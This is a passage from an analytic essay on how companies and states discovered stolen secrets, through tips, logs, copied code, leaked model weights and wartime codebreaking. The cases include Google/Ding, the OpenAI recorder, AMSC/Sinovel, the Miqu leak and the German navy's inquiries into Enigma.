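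Companies receive tips too. DuPont, the American chemical company, had spent decades improving a process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, paper and plastics. From the 1990s Walter Liew, a businessman in California, hired former DuPont engineers to help him reproduce the process. His company then sold designs to firms controlled by the Chinese government, under contracts worth more than $20 million.

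In 2010 DuPont received an anonymous letter accusing Liew and an engineer who worked with him of selling its technology. Unlike Whitworth's letters, it gave investigators names to look up. DuPont investigated, went to the FBI and sued Liew in 2011. When agents searched his home that July, one who understood Mandarin heard him tell his wife to deny knowing about the keys to a safe deposit box. Agents followed her to the bank. A jury convicted Liew of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

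DuPont could have learned very little about this theft from its computer logs. Robert Maegerle, the engineer who supplied much of the detail, had retired in 1991, and he passed on information from his papers and memory, which DuPont could not monitor.

### What Google found when it looked back

Google kept far better records of its employees than the Navy had of Walker, but it still needed a tip. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined the company in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its data centres for training AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google logged file transfers from its network, and automated tools and human analysts regularly checked the logs for suspicious activity.

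Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that this removed details the monitoring software relied on, such as the names of a document's authors and the internal folder it came from. The logs therefore recorded the uploads without any sign that they were confidential.

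The volume of data made them even harder to notice. The Wire China's account of the trial reports that Google's software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. If a monitoring rule flagged only one innocent event in 10,000, analysts would have 600 false alarms to examine every day.

Google first noticed Ding uploading files in early December 2023, when he added another 66 to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team worried that he was about to change jobs and poach colleagues. On 8 December Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video. Ding said that he had no other job and was not looking for one, and that the files were evidence of his work at Google. He signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted everything, and Fuller closed the case.

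Ding was in fact the chief executive of a start-up in China. It was one in the morning there during the call, and Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding looked dishevelled. Two weeks earlier, Ding had told investors from a stage in Beijing that his company could replicate Google's computing platform.

Ding resigned on 26 December. Around 29 December, somebody outside Google, whose identity is not public, told the company about the presentation in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's network access, searched his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, which had begun about 19 months earlier.

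The tip made the logs useful because investigators then knew whose records to read. At six million events a day, Google's software would have recorded about 3.5 billion uploads and downloads in those 19 months, an average of about 20,000 for each of the company's roughly 180,000 employees. An investigator can sort 20,000 entries by destination and look at the ones that went to a personal account.

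Investigators also reviewed security camera footage, which showed that another employee had scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his building on 4, 6 and 8 December, the last of these the day of Fuller's interview. The scans made it appear that he was at work in California. Google had a tool that compared where employees scanned their badges with the locations of their internet addresses, and it was supposed to alert the security team if they didn't match. It failed to flag Ding, whose laptop was in China. His intern told the court that he had asked her to scan the badge, and that employees often did this for one another after Google required them to return to the office.

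Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's handling of the insider threat was "horrific". That criticism seems harsh for the summer of 2022, when Ding had got around the software, but it is fairer for 8 December, when Google had a suspect, a false story and the same logs that exposed him three weeks later. Fuller took Ding's word that the files were gone, and nobody seems to have checked for earlier uploads.

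How long a company keeps its logs also matters. If Google had deleted them after a year, its review in late December 2023 would have missed everything before late December 2022, including nearly 600 documents that Ding uploaded in the first three months. The FBI would still have found copies in his personal account, but Google might not have known enough to call the FBI before he left. Agents searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

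On the morning after the tip, Ding tried to destroy some of the evidence by deleting thousands of PDF files from his work laptop and emptying the trash folder. Google's logs, which he could not delete, also recorded these deletions.

A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he ruled that no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government when he copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023. Much of the evidence about the government, such as Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme, dated from late 2023. The logs showed when he copied the files, which helped the defence on this point.

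The logs also were not evidence that Ding had used the files. Prosecutors did not show that he had sent them to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. His lawyers argued that the files were personal notes and contained no real trade secrets.

The seven theft convictions stand. Chhabria called the copying a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", but on 1 September he sentenced Ding to only one day less than a year in prison. He also ordered two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

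### The recorder at OpenAI

Searches work best against a thief who has to leave something behind. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port on the back of a television, in a San Francisco conference room that the company's executives used. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) dates the installation to about 28 September. Staff found the recorder during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which cites the Financial Times.

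This account comes mostly from prosecutors, and no court has ruled on it. They accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and was not authorized to attend meetings in the room. He has pleaded not guilty.

The recorder's contents were encrypted, so OpenAI could not play them to find out who had made them. Security footage from before the discovery showed Alfozan near the room on several dates. Staff then put a camera in the room, presumably expecting the recorder's owner to come back for it. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli report based on the criminal complaint, says that the camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October. He allegedly left a bag unattended in another room the same day, and security staff searched it and found a similar recorder, his wallet and his identity card. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.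 He had a ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October.

The two-day gap between installation and discovery applies only to the device behind the television. Prosecutors said in October that the former engineer's phone contained photographs of at least one other hidden recorder, as CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports. In a filing on 23 November, they said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September on his computer, with AI-generated transcripts of some, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). If prosecutors are right, the bugging went undetected for several weeks, and the device OpenAI found was one of the last in a series.

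Alfozan is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets, though they say many of the recordings may contain trade secrets and that he was in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government. His lawyers deny any covert ties to the Saudi government and, according to Antena 3, describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. The judge remarked that, for the moment, the case involved "no spy story", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

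Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that, according to OpenAI, nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in a meeting room could not have copied weights. It also had to stay in the room to work, and somebody had to return to collect the recordings, whereas a person who copies a file over a network may never need to return. This gave OpenAI two chances to notice the recording.

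### Stolen data on sale

Thieves sometimes expose an old theft by selling what they took. In August 2013 intruders copied user data, including names, telephone numbers, dates of birth and scrambled passwords, from the internet company Yahoo, which did not notice. Two years later Andrew Komarov, of the security firm InfoArmor, found a group of criminals selling a huge database of Yahoo users. He told reporters that three buyers had paid about $300,000 each. He alerted law enforcement, and in November 2016 American officials gave the company files that a third party had described as Yahoo user data.

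A company can test a claim that its user records were stolen by checking a sample of the alleged records against its own database. An outsider might guess a date of birth, but would find it very hard to invent thousands of scrambled passwords that match the company's. Since people change their passwords, the matches can also give a rough date for the theft.

Yahoo's outside experts concluded that the data looked genuine. In December 2016 the company announced that the theft, which had gone undetected for more than three years, affected more than a billion accounts. Ten months later it raised the figure to all three billion. Marissa Mayer, Yahoo's former chief executive, told a Senate committee in November 2017 that the company still had not identified the intrusion.

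Yahoo heard about the theft because the sellers had to show the stolen data to strangers to find buyers. Someone who steals a secret for his own use doesn't need to do this.

### Records that the share holders control

Ding had to move Google's files across Google's network, and the recorder at OpenAI was in OpenAI's conference room. Passive pooling, by contrast, happens on the share holders' own machines, and their managers decide what those machines log. The owner's records would contain only the protocol's normal messages and the delivery of the share, which the owner approved.

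This rules out the method that worked at Google, where a tip in December 2023 led investigators to stored records of what happened in May 2022. An owner that received a similar tip about a share holder could search years of its own logs and find nothing wrong, even if the tip was true. Any surviving evidence would be on the holder's side.

A contract could require each holder to send the owner logs that the holder's staff can't alter. These logs would help against a careless holder or a single dishonest employee. They would help less against managers who control the building, because someone could remove a disk and copy it on a machine that sends no logs.

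DuPont's position was closer to that of an owner whose share holders have pooled their shares. Other people already had the information, and DuPont learned of the theft from a letter by someone who knew about it. An employee of a share holder could also write such a letter, but the owner might have no records of its own to check it against.

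## Products and code that gave the theft away

A company that steals a design usually wants to build something with it, and the owner may later come across the result. Even an owner with no informant and no useful logs can discover the theft this way, if they can see the product, or at least a drawing of it, and recognize a distinctive feature of the stolen design. That feature must also be unlikely to have been invented independently, since competitors who work on the same problems and follow the same technical standards can arrive at similar features on their own.

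Useless details are often the best evidence of copying. Two engineers who both want a fast machine may arrive at the same good design, but they have no reason to make the same minor mistake. If three unrelated bugs would each appear in one in a hundred independently written programs, the chance that a competitor's program has all three by coincidence is about one in a million. The chance is higher if both programmers could have copied the bugs from the same textbook. An owner who checks 10,000 such details should also expect about a hundred matches by chance.

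### AMSC and Sinovel

AMSC, formerly American Superconductor, makes electronics and software that control wind turbines. In 2010 the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel accounted for more than two thirds of AMSC's $315 million revenue. In March 2011 Sinovel began turning away deliveries without explanation. When AMSC announced this on 5 April, its shares fell 40 per cent in a day. Its managers spent the next two months trying to save the relationship.

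That June, three AMSC technicians climbed a Sinovel turbine in the Gobi Desert to look into a fault (Riley and Vance, 2012, *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies*). AMSC had been testing a new version of its control software on the turbine. The software should have shut the turbine down when the test ended several weeks earlier, but the blades were still turning. The technicians copied the software and sent it to AMSC's research centre in Klagenfurt, Austria.

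Engineers there found that the turbine was running an altered version of their own program. They concluded that Sinovel must have had the source code, the text that programmers write and edit, because customers normally receive only the compiled program, which a machine can run but which is hard to change. The software was unreleased, so Sinovel could not plausibly have written it independently. Daniel McGahn, who had just become chief executive, learned of the finding by phone on 15 June.

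AMSC's investigators soon had three suspects, all working in Klagenfurt. Log files showed somebody had loaded the altered code onto the turbine on 2 and 10 June, and two of the three had not been in China on those days. The third was Dejan Karabasevic, who ran the automation engineering department. He had given notice in March and was using up his holiday, but he still had a company email account to answer questions while his bosses looked for a successor.

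Karabasevic had been opening that account from China. Investigators matched the network addresses he used to Sinovel's offices, factories and wind farms. Specialists then recovered data he had tried to wipe from his company laptop, including hundreds of messages about the code between him and three Sinovel employees. He had sent the source code in one of those messages.

Austrian police arrested Karabasevic on 1 July, according to Greentech Media's *AMSC Employee Pleads Guilty to Passing Code to Sinovel*. He confessed to reprogramming the software in a Beijing flat that Sinovel provided. Investigators found a six-year contract worth $1.7 million, signed by Sinovel's president, in a locked cupboard there. An Austrian court sentenced him to a year in jail that September, and Sinovel immediately denied having bought anything from him, according to North American Windpower's *Ex-AMSC Engineer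 Sentenced To Jail For Industrial Espionage*.

To guard against theft, AMSC kept the control software on a server in Klagenfurt that outsiders could not reach over the internet, and it built the most sensitive components in the United States. These precautions did little to stop a senior engineer with legitimate access. According to the American indictment, quoted in Green Building Advisor's *A Chinese Firm Is Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets*, Sinovel emailed him a contract on 26 February 2011, and he copied source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin nine days later.

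The theft was discovered 100 days after that copy was made, but it may have gone undetected for longer. In July, AMSC's investigators opened a turbine at another site and found a near-copy of the company's power converter, running software that Sinovel had obtained the year before and decrypted.

The courts took much longer. American prosecutors charged Sinovel in June 2013, and a jury convicted it on 24 January 2018, according to the US Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. Sinovel had also put software compiled from the stolen code into several turbines in Massachusetts, and the American builders of those turbines helped the prosecution. The judge found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million and fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the legal maximum. Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million in a settlement.

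AMSC was lucky to be able to see Sinovel's copy of its software in use. AMSC technicians still serviced Sinovel's turbines, and Sinovel ran the copy on one that AMSC was using for a test.

### Cisco and Huawei

Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, did not have Huawei's source code when it sued the company on 23 January 2003. In announcing the suit, Cisco (2003) alleged that the operating system of Huawei's routers contained text strings, file names and bugs identical to those in Cisco's own software. Cisco later added that Huawei's routers identified themselves to other machines on a network as Cisco products, according to the South China Morning Post's *Cisco expands Huawei charges*.

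Cisco conceded that Huawei could also have programmed the false identity deliberately. A manufacturer might do this so that its routers work smoothly with the market leader's. The bugs were probably better evidence, because compatibility doesn't require copying a bug, except in the rare case where other equipment depends on it.

Huawei soon acknowledged that an employee had obtained some of the disputed code from a third party in 1999 and that another had used it in development (IT World Canada, 2003). Cisco first raised concerns in December 2002, three to four years later. Huawei had entered the North American market only that spring and had shipped about 640 routers and switches there. Cisco could presumably have bought one abroad earlier, but it had less reason to take apart the products of a company not yet competing with it at home.

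The lawsuit allowed a closer comparison. In June 2004 a neutral expert examined both companies' source code and found nearly identical versions of strcmp, a routine that compares two pieces of text. Even the programmers' comments and the spacing matched. The compiler discards comments, which are notes for human readers, so Cisco could not have found this match by examining a router.

The routine had almost no commercial value, since any competent programmer could write one in minutes. But the expert called the resemblance "beyond coincidence" and concluded that Huawei had copied the code electronically. These findings come from excerpts that Cisco chose and published years later. According to Light Reading, Huawei blamed rogue developers, and its own expert witness found only "some localized similarities". Huawei's admission shows that some copying took place, but the extent is still disputed.

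### Waymo and Uber

Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, saw a competitor's design because of a supplier's mistake. On 13 December 2016, a company that made parts for lidar, the laser sensors such cars use to detect obstacles, copied a Waymo employee into an email headed "OTTO FILES". The attachment was a drawing of a circuit board for Otto, a start-up that Uber had recently acquired. Anthony Levandowski, a co-founder of Otto, had been a manager at Waymo until that January.

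Waymo (2017) alleged in its complaint that the board shared several unique characteristics with its own latest design. It claimed the position and orientation of the lasers on the board among its secrets. An engineer has some freedom in choosing these, so a close match would be good evidence of copying, though physical constraints could explain part of the match.

Waymo's public account, *A note on our lawsuit against Otto and Uber* (2017), begins the story of the discovery with this email, but the complaint shows that Waymo was already suspicious. In the summer of 2016 it began looking into the departures of several employees who had left for Otto. It found that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files in December 2015 and then reformatted his laptop. The complaint does not date this finding but implies that it came before the email, in which case Waymo learned of the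 copying within a year. The drawing arrived almost exactly a year after the download and was evidence that somebody was using the files.

Waymo then asked Nevada for public records. In a September 2016 filing, Otto had told regulators that it had a custom-built lidar system with 64 lasers. Waymo called this the final piece of the puzzle, but the number of lasers was weak evidence of copying, because the ready-made lidar that Uber had used before also had 64. The filing mainly confirmed that Uber now had its own design.

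Uber denied using Waymo's secrets. The companies settled during the trial in February 2018 for Uber shares worth about $245 million, so no jury decided whether the board was a copy. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one internal document, and President Trump pardoned him the following January.

### Motorola and Hytera

A rival's similar product can make the owner of a secret suspicious for years without proving theft. Motorola and the Chinese company Hytera both make two-way radios for police forces and other professional users. In June 2008 a Motorola engineer in Malaysia, who was secretly on Hytera's payroll, downloaded more than a hundred documents at Hytera's request. He and a colleague eventually took more than 10,000, along with source code, according to Judge Hamilton's appeal ruling in *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024). From 2010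 Hytera sold radios that might be hard to tell apart from Motorola's in use.

The similarity alone did not prove theft, because a competitor could have matched the features of Motorola's radios on its own. Both companies' radios follow the same published standard so that customers can mix brands, and both companies were competing for the same buyers.

The most telling evidence was in Hytera's code, which contained small errors from Motorola's version in the same places. But when Motorola sued in March 2017, it did not yet know that Hytera had put Motorola's source code into its radios. According to Motorola Solutions' *History of Case*, the company learned this during pre-trial discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant material.

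To avoid discovery, Hytera's engineers discussed rewriting the software to look different from Motorola's. In a document dated 1 August 2008, one of the former Motorola engineers recommended an option with "a low chance of detection" if Motorola took the code apart, according to a court ruling quoted in Urgent Communications' *Hytera-Motorola Solutions trade-secret trial set to begin Nov. 1*.

Nearly nine years passed between the first downloads and the lawsuit, but it is harder to establish how long Motorola took to discover the theft. The time limit for suing over trade secrets generally runs from the day the owner knew, or should have known, of the theft. Hytera said that Motorola had waited for sales to grow so it could claim the profits. The court allowed a month to gather evidence on this question, but the judge was still addressing the resulting dispute nearly eight months later, in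 *Motorola Solutions Inc v. Hytera Communications Corp* (2018).

The jury rejected Hytera's argument in February 2020 and awarded Motorola $764.6 million. The trial judge later cut the award to $543.7 million, and the appeal court ordered a further reduction. Hytera admitted at trial that engineers had taken documents but denied that others in the company knew, according to *Motorola Wins $764 Million in Radio Trade Secret Trial* (2020) by Kirkland & Ellis, Motorola's lawyers. In January 2025 Hytera pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal Motorola's technology (Critical Comms, *Hytera pleads guilty to conspiring to steal tech from Motorola*, 2025).

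If an owner in Motorola's position sues with only a similar product as evidence, it may lose for lack of proof, but if it waits for better evidence, a court may decide that it should have known about the theft earlier.

### Urenco's design in Iran

The owner of a stolen weapon design may never see what the thief has built, because states rarely sell their secret equipment or submit to another country's courts. Inspections can sometimes expose it. In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and found a pilot plant where Iran had already installed more than a hundred centrifuges.

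Iran claimed to have developed its centrifuges itself, from published research and computer simulations. But experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency recognised an early European design, of the kind that Khan had taken from Urenco's plant in the Netherlands. Designers have to choose the shapes and materials of a centrifuge's many parts, and only through testing do they learn which combinations survive at very high speed. Someone who knows the European machines can therefore recognise a close copy.

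The experts also looked for evidence of the work that inventing a centrifuge independently would have required, which should have left years of failed rotors and test results. In August 2003 the agency reported that, in its experts' view, Iran could not have got so far without testing the machines with uranium, which Iran denied doing.

Inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium in swabs from Natanz. Iran said it had never made such material and that the particles had come in on imported components. This explanation meant giving up its claim to have built the centrifuges unaided. Iran also admitted receiving centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary in about 1987. In 2005 the agency compared the particles with samples from Pakistani components, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation that the contamination came from abroad.

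The Dutch had suspected Khan as early as 1975, but the centrifuges revealed another recipient of the stolen design about 16 years after it received the drawings.

### Hacking tools that changed hands

An intelligence agency that hacks a computer has to send it some of the agency's secret software, such as an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software). If the computer's operators notice and record the attack, they may be able to copy the exploit and use it themselves.

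In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a large collection of hacking tools belonging to the Equation Group, a name that security companies use for hackers widely linked to the NSA. Two years later the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a group that American officials and other researchers link to China, had used a version of one of these tools in March 2016, 13 months before the leak. Buckeye therefore could not have got it from the published files.

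Symantec had records of the 2016 attacks, but until the leak outsiders had no original to compare them with. Anyone trying to recognize a stolen secret in a product or code needs a copy of the secret, or at least a detailed description, and the agency that has one may prefer to say nothing.

Buckeye's version of the tool differed from the published one, and Symantec found no sign that Buckeye had the larger set of software the Equation Group used in its attacks. Symantec therefore thought Buckeye had most likely captured traces of the tool during an attack and rebuilt it. It considered theft from an Equation Group server, or by an insider, less likely on the technical evidence but could not rule it out.

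Check Point, another security company, published a similar finding in February 2021. It compared a Windows exploit that Microsoft had attributed to a Chinese group known as APT31 with one in the Shadow Brokers' files, and concluded that APT31's version was a clone. Researchers had reasonably assumed that the group wrote the exploit itself. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in 2017 after Lockheed Martin's security staff reported an attack that used it. Check Point named the clone Jian, after a double-edged Chinese sword.

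Check Point did not believe that different people had written the two programs independently, because they shared too many details of construction. It relied on dates to judge who had copied whom. The Equation Group's version went back to at least 2013, while APT31 seems to have built its own in 2014 and used it from 2015. Hackers can falsify the dates in their files, but it is hard to see why both groups would have done so in a way that produced this sequence.

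The public learned of Buckeye's copying three years after its first known use, and of APT31's after about six years. The NSA may have known about either case much earlier, but it has not said whether it did.

### Model weights in public

The clearest public example involving model weights began on 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a large language model named "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The user did not explain where the model came from. A link appeared on the message board 4chan at about the same time.

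Users soon suspected that the model came from Mistral, a French AI company. Its instructions for formatting questions were the same as those for Mistral's models, and its test scores were close to those of Mistral Medium, which customers could use only through the company's servers. Some users asked both models the same questions and got answers with nearly identical wording.

A long matching answer is strong evidence because a language model writes text piece by piece, and each choice affects the next. Even if two unrelated models chose the same next word 90 per cent of the time, a generous assumption for an open-ended question, they would agree on a hundred words in a row only about once in 38,000 answers. On a question with one standard answer, such as the text of a famous poem, a match would be much weaker evidence. Users also had to consider that somebody might have distilled a different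 model from Mistral's answers.

On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on X and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He wrote that the files were a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had trained starting from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already published. He did not say that it was Mistral Medium, or whether the watermark, a hidden mark in the copy, had helped Mistral identify the customer. Mistral did not demand that Hugging Face take the files down, and Mensch joked on the site that the uploader might consider giving credit.

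The confirmation came only three days after the upload. The theft may have gone undetected for much longer, because Mistral did not say when the employee first copied the files. If he had run the model privately, strangers would have had no answers to compare.

The known cases since then have mostly involved model weights that were already public or about to be. In June 2024, two Stanford students withdrew a model called Llama3-V and apologised after Chinese developers accused their team of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Anyone could download MiniCPM's weights, but the students had presented the model as their own work. The next month, somebody leaked the largest Llama 3.1 model a day before Meta released it.

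The evidence of copying in that case was strong. MiniCPM's developers had trained it to read characters from ancient bamboo strips, using images that they had labelled themselves and never published. When they tested both models on 1,000 such characters, 87 per cent of the answers were identical, and the models made many of the same mistakes. Other models built on Llama 3 gave no matching answers, so the shared base model could not explain the similarity.

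An accusation made in July 2025 rested on much weaker evidence. An anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI compared the published weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model with those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It calculated how widely the weights in each layer varied and found that the pattern across layers had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Huawei denied building Pangu on another company's model, and Pangu's developers replied that the same method gave scores of 0.84 to 0.87 for other pairs of models that nobody had accused of copying. If unrelated models can score that high, 0.927 is little more than a reason to investigate further.

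## Use that was concealed or misread

Engineers who have a suspected copy of a program or a model's weights can compare it with the original, but many stolen secrets never end up in anything the owner can examine. An admiral who has read the enemy's orders can send an aircraft to the right patch of ocean, and nothing about the aircraft shows how he knew where to send it. When a thief builds a bomb from a stolen design, the design's owner may detect only the explosion, from thousands of miles away. A thief can use secrets like these for years without exposing the theft, and an owner who does become suspicious may suspect the wrong thing.

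### How the Allies hid what they read

In the Second World War, German forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine that changed its letter substitutions with every keystroke. Polish codebreakers had solved it in the 1930s and passed their methods to Britain and France. In March 1944 alone, staff at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, worked on more than 100,000 messages, excluding German naval traffic, and found the keys to over half, according to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*. The resulting intelligence, known as Ultra, influenced nearly every major battle in the West.

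Allied commanders could act on Ultra only if a second source, such as a prisoner's interrogation or a radio bearing on an enemy transmitter, could explain their knowledge. A commander without such a cover story was supposed to let the opportunity pass. If a decrypted order gave a U-boat's position, for example, commanders could send an aircraft to "sight" it before the attack. The crew would see the aircraft and blame bad luck. Since Allied aircraft also found U-boats without help from codebreakers, the German navy could infer very little about its cipher from the sighting.

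The Allies also had to hide Ultra from their own side. Reports often attributed it to an invented secret agent, "Boniface". A post-war study in the NSA's records describes how some 28 American officers handled the material at army and air headquarters in Europe. They kept it in guarded tents or vans that only authorised people could enter, and advised generals on how to use it without endangering the source. Messages reached them by one-time pad or by Typex, a British cipher machine. This mattered because the Germans were reading some of the Allies' other ciphers, and a careless reference to Ultra in one of those could have exposed the source.

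### The inquiries that cleared Enigma

Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected the truth more than once. In September 1941 he told the Naval War Staff in Berlin that either the enemy had broken the ciphers or somebody was committing treason. The staff reported back in October. A digest of the historian Timothy Mulligan's research, published by the Naval Submarine League, sets out the four incidents it considered:

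| What worried the navy | How the staff explained it |
|---|---|
| A British message showed U-boats that were still on their way to the South Atlantic | They had sent radio signals off Spain, and one had sunk a tanker |
| A British submarine surprised two U-boats at a remote refuelling point | It was probably scouting likely refuelling places, since a trap would have used more than one submarine |
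| The British captured a supply ship and a U-boat | The crews had had time to destroy the most important code books |
| A British shipping order seemed to take account of German patrols | Sightings, air reconnaissance and radio bearings could have revealed them |

The British had seized an Enigma machine from another U-boat in May, as well as cipher papers from German weather ships. By October they were reading U-boat messages about 26 hours after transmission. The staff wrongly concluded that the cipher was safe.

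Each of the staff's explanations was plausible, but the staff had to believe all of them at once. Suppose that each of the three incidents other than the captures had a one in three chance of happening if the cipher was secure, and was almost certain if it was broken. One such incident would favour a broken cipher by three to one, and three independent incidents would favour it by 27 to one. This overstates the case if the staff had picked the most suspicious incidents out of hundreds, or if a single cause, such as excellent British direction-finding, explained several of them. The staff also knew that Allied agents were active and that too many German offices could read U-boat traffic, so although its answer was wrong, it was not foolish on the evidence of October 1941.

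The German navy's belief that its ciphers were secure became harder to defend as the evidence grew. In early August 1943, Allied forces turned up at every U-boat rendezvous for more than a week. That month a German agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading the orders sent to U-boats. The Naval War Staff's diary called this "very improbable", though the staff ordered another check. Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, finds that the navy's investigators used flawed methods and refused to take fairly obvious signs seriously. They preferred to blame agents and, above all, Allied radar.

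The worst alarm came in March 1944, after the Allies had sunk two supply ships within a month in the remote Indian Ocean. The commander of a U-boat that had been refuelling from the second ship signalled, "Presumably provisionings have been systematically compromised." Within days the German navy was sending out emergency cipher settings based on crew members' names and service numbers. Someone who had captured a machine and its key lists would not have known these details, but codebreakers who worked out the settings from the messages did not need them. The American naval history *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher* concludes that the Germans were guarding against capture and betrayal instead of codebreaking. The final German inquiry decided that the Allies could have located the ships from radio signals alone.

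The American codebreakers had wondered how suspicious Allied behaviour looked to the Germans. They counted 48 major U-boat meetings between September 1943 and March 1944, and participants had reported Allied forces at 21 of them. They thought the pattern was irregular enough that the Germans could attribute it to the number of Allied patrols, except in the southern Indian Ocean, where there were few.

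German codebreakers had one more chance that month to discover that the Allies were reading German messages. They decrypted a very accurate American estimate of the submarine U-843's position, which came from Ultra. The submarine's commander told headquarters that he had not noticed anyone observing him. But he had sent a radio message a few days earlier, and the Americans could have calculated his position from a good bearing on it.

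Accounts differ on how much the Germans understood. In 1939 they found decrypted German messages among captured Polish papers, which was direct evidence that somebody had broken Enigma before the war. Meyer argues in *Der Fall WICHER*, an article for the NSA, that the Germans were more suspicious than they later admitted. They questioned Polish officers, who knew about the success but could not explain the method. Parts of the German forces later restricted what their staff could send by Enigma, and they ordered 12,000 improved rotors, which were nearly ready when the war ended.

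Meyer makes a good case that the Germans were less confident in the machine than the post-war interviews suggest. But they never made the fairly simple changes that would have shut the codebreakers out, and they would hardly have kept using the machine if they had understood how thoroughly the Allies were reading it. They also failed to put their evidence together. The navy apparently never heard about the Polish papers, and the high command's cipher office never heard about the agent in Washington.

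The Allies were better at detecting that their own ciphers had been broken. After heavy convoy losses in March 1943 they investigated, showed in May that the Germans were reading one of the Allied naval ciphers, and replaced it in June. Reading U-boat messages helped them do this, because the messages contained information the Germans had taken from Allied signals.

Thousands of people in Britain, the United States and the war theatres knew that the Allies were reading important German messages, but Meyer notes that only a handful knew which ones and how. The two codebreaking centres in the Washington area alone had about 13,000 workers. The secret lasted almost thirty years after the war. A Polish book disclosed the pre-war success against the Enigma cipher machine in 1967, but former German officers dismissed it. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, former head of the German navy's codebreaking service,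 wrote that Enigma had been secure, partly because the Allies would surely have boasted about breaking it. A memoir by the journalist Malcolm Muggeridge mentioned the codebreaking in 1973, according to a note in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*. The following year F. W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* made it widely known, and Britain confirmed it.

### What the Soviet test revealed

On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its paper filters. The new American detection system had already produced 111 alerts, all with natural causes such as earthquakes, according to Burr (2009). This one led to more flights, some of them British, and to the conclusion that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. President Truman announced it on 23 September. Soviet leaders had hoped to keep the 29 August test secret and had not known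 that anyone could detect it.

The US Navy got its best samples from rain. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford write in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* that their laboratory collected rainwater from aluminium roofs in Alaska and Washington, then added a chemical that made the radioactive particles settle. Chemists could then separate the elements in the sediment and measure each one.

The proportions of these elements gave the age of the debris. A nuclear explosion produces many radioactive substances in roughly known proportions, and each decays at its own rate. Cerium-141, for example, loses half its radioactivity in about 33 days, while cerium-144 takes about 285 days. After 33 days, 50 per cent of the cerium-141 and 92 per cent of the cerium-144 remain, so the ratio of cerium-141 to cerium-144 has fallen to about 54 per cent of its starting value. A chemist can calculate the date of the explosion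 from that ratio. Friedman's group concluded that the explosion had probably happened no earlier than 24 August, and the Air Force narrowed the date to between 27 and 30 August.

The samples also contained plutonium. The Air Force concluded that the bomb had a plutonium core inside a uranium tamper, a heavy layer that holds the core together slightly longer as it explodes. The American bomb dropped on Nagasaki had both features. But analysts could learn only the bomb's materials from debris, because the explosion destroyed the shapes and dimensions that could have identified a copied design. The United States had announced in 1945 that it had made plutonium for bombs, and uranium was an obvious choice for a tamper, so an independent Soviet design could easily have left the same debris.

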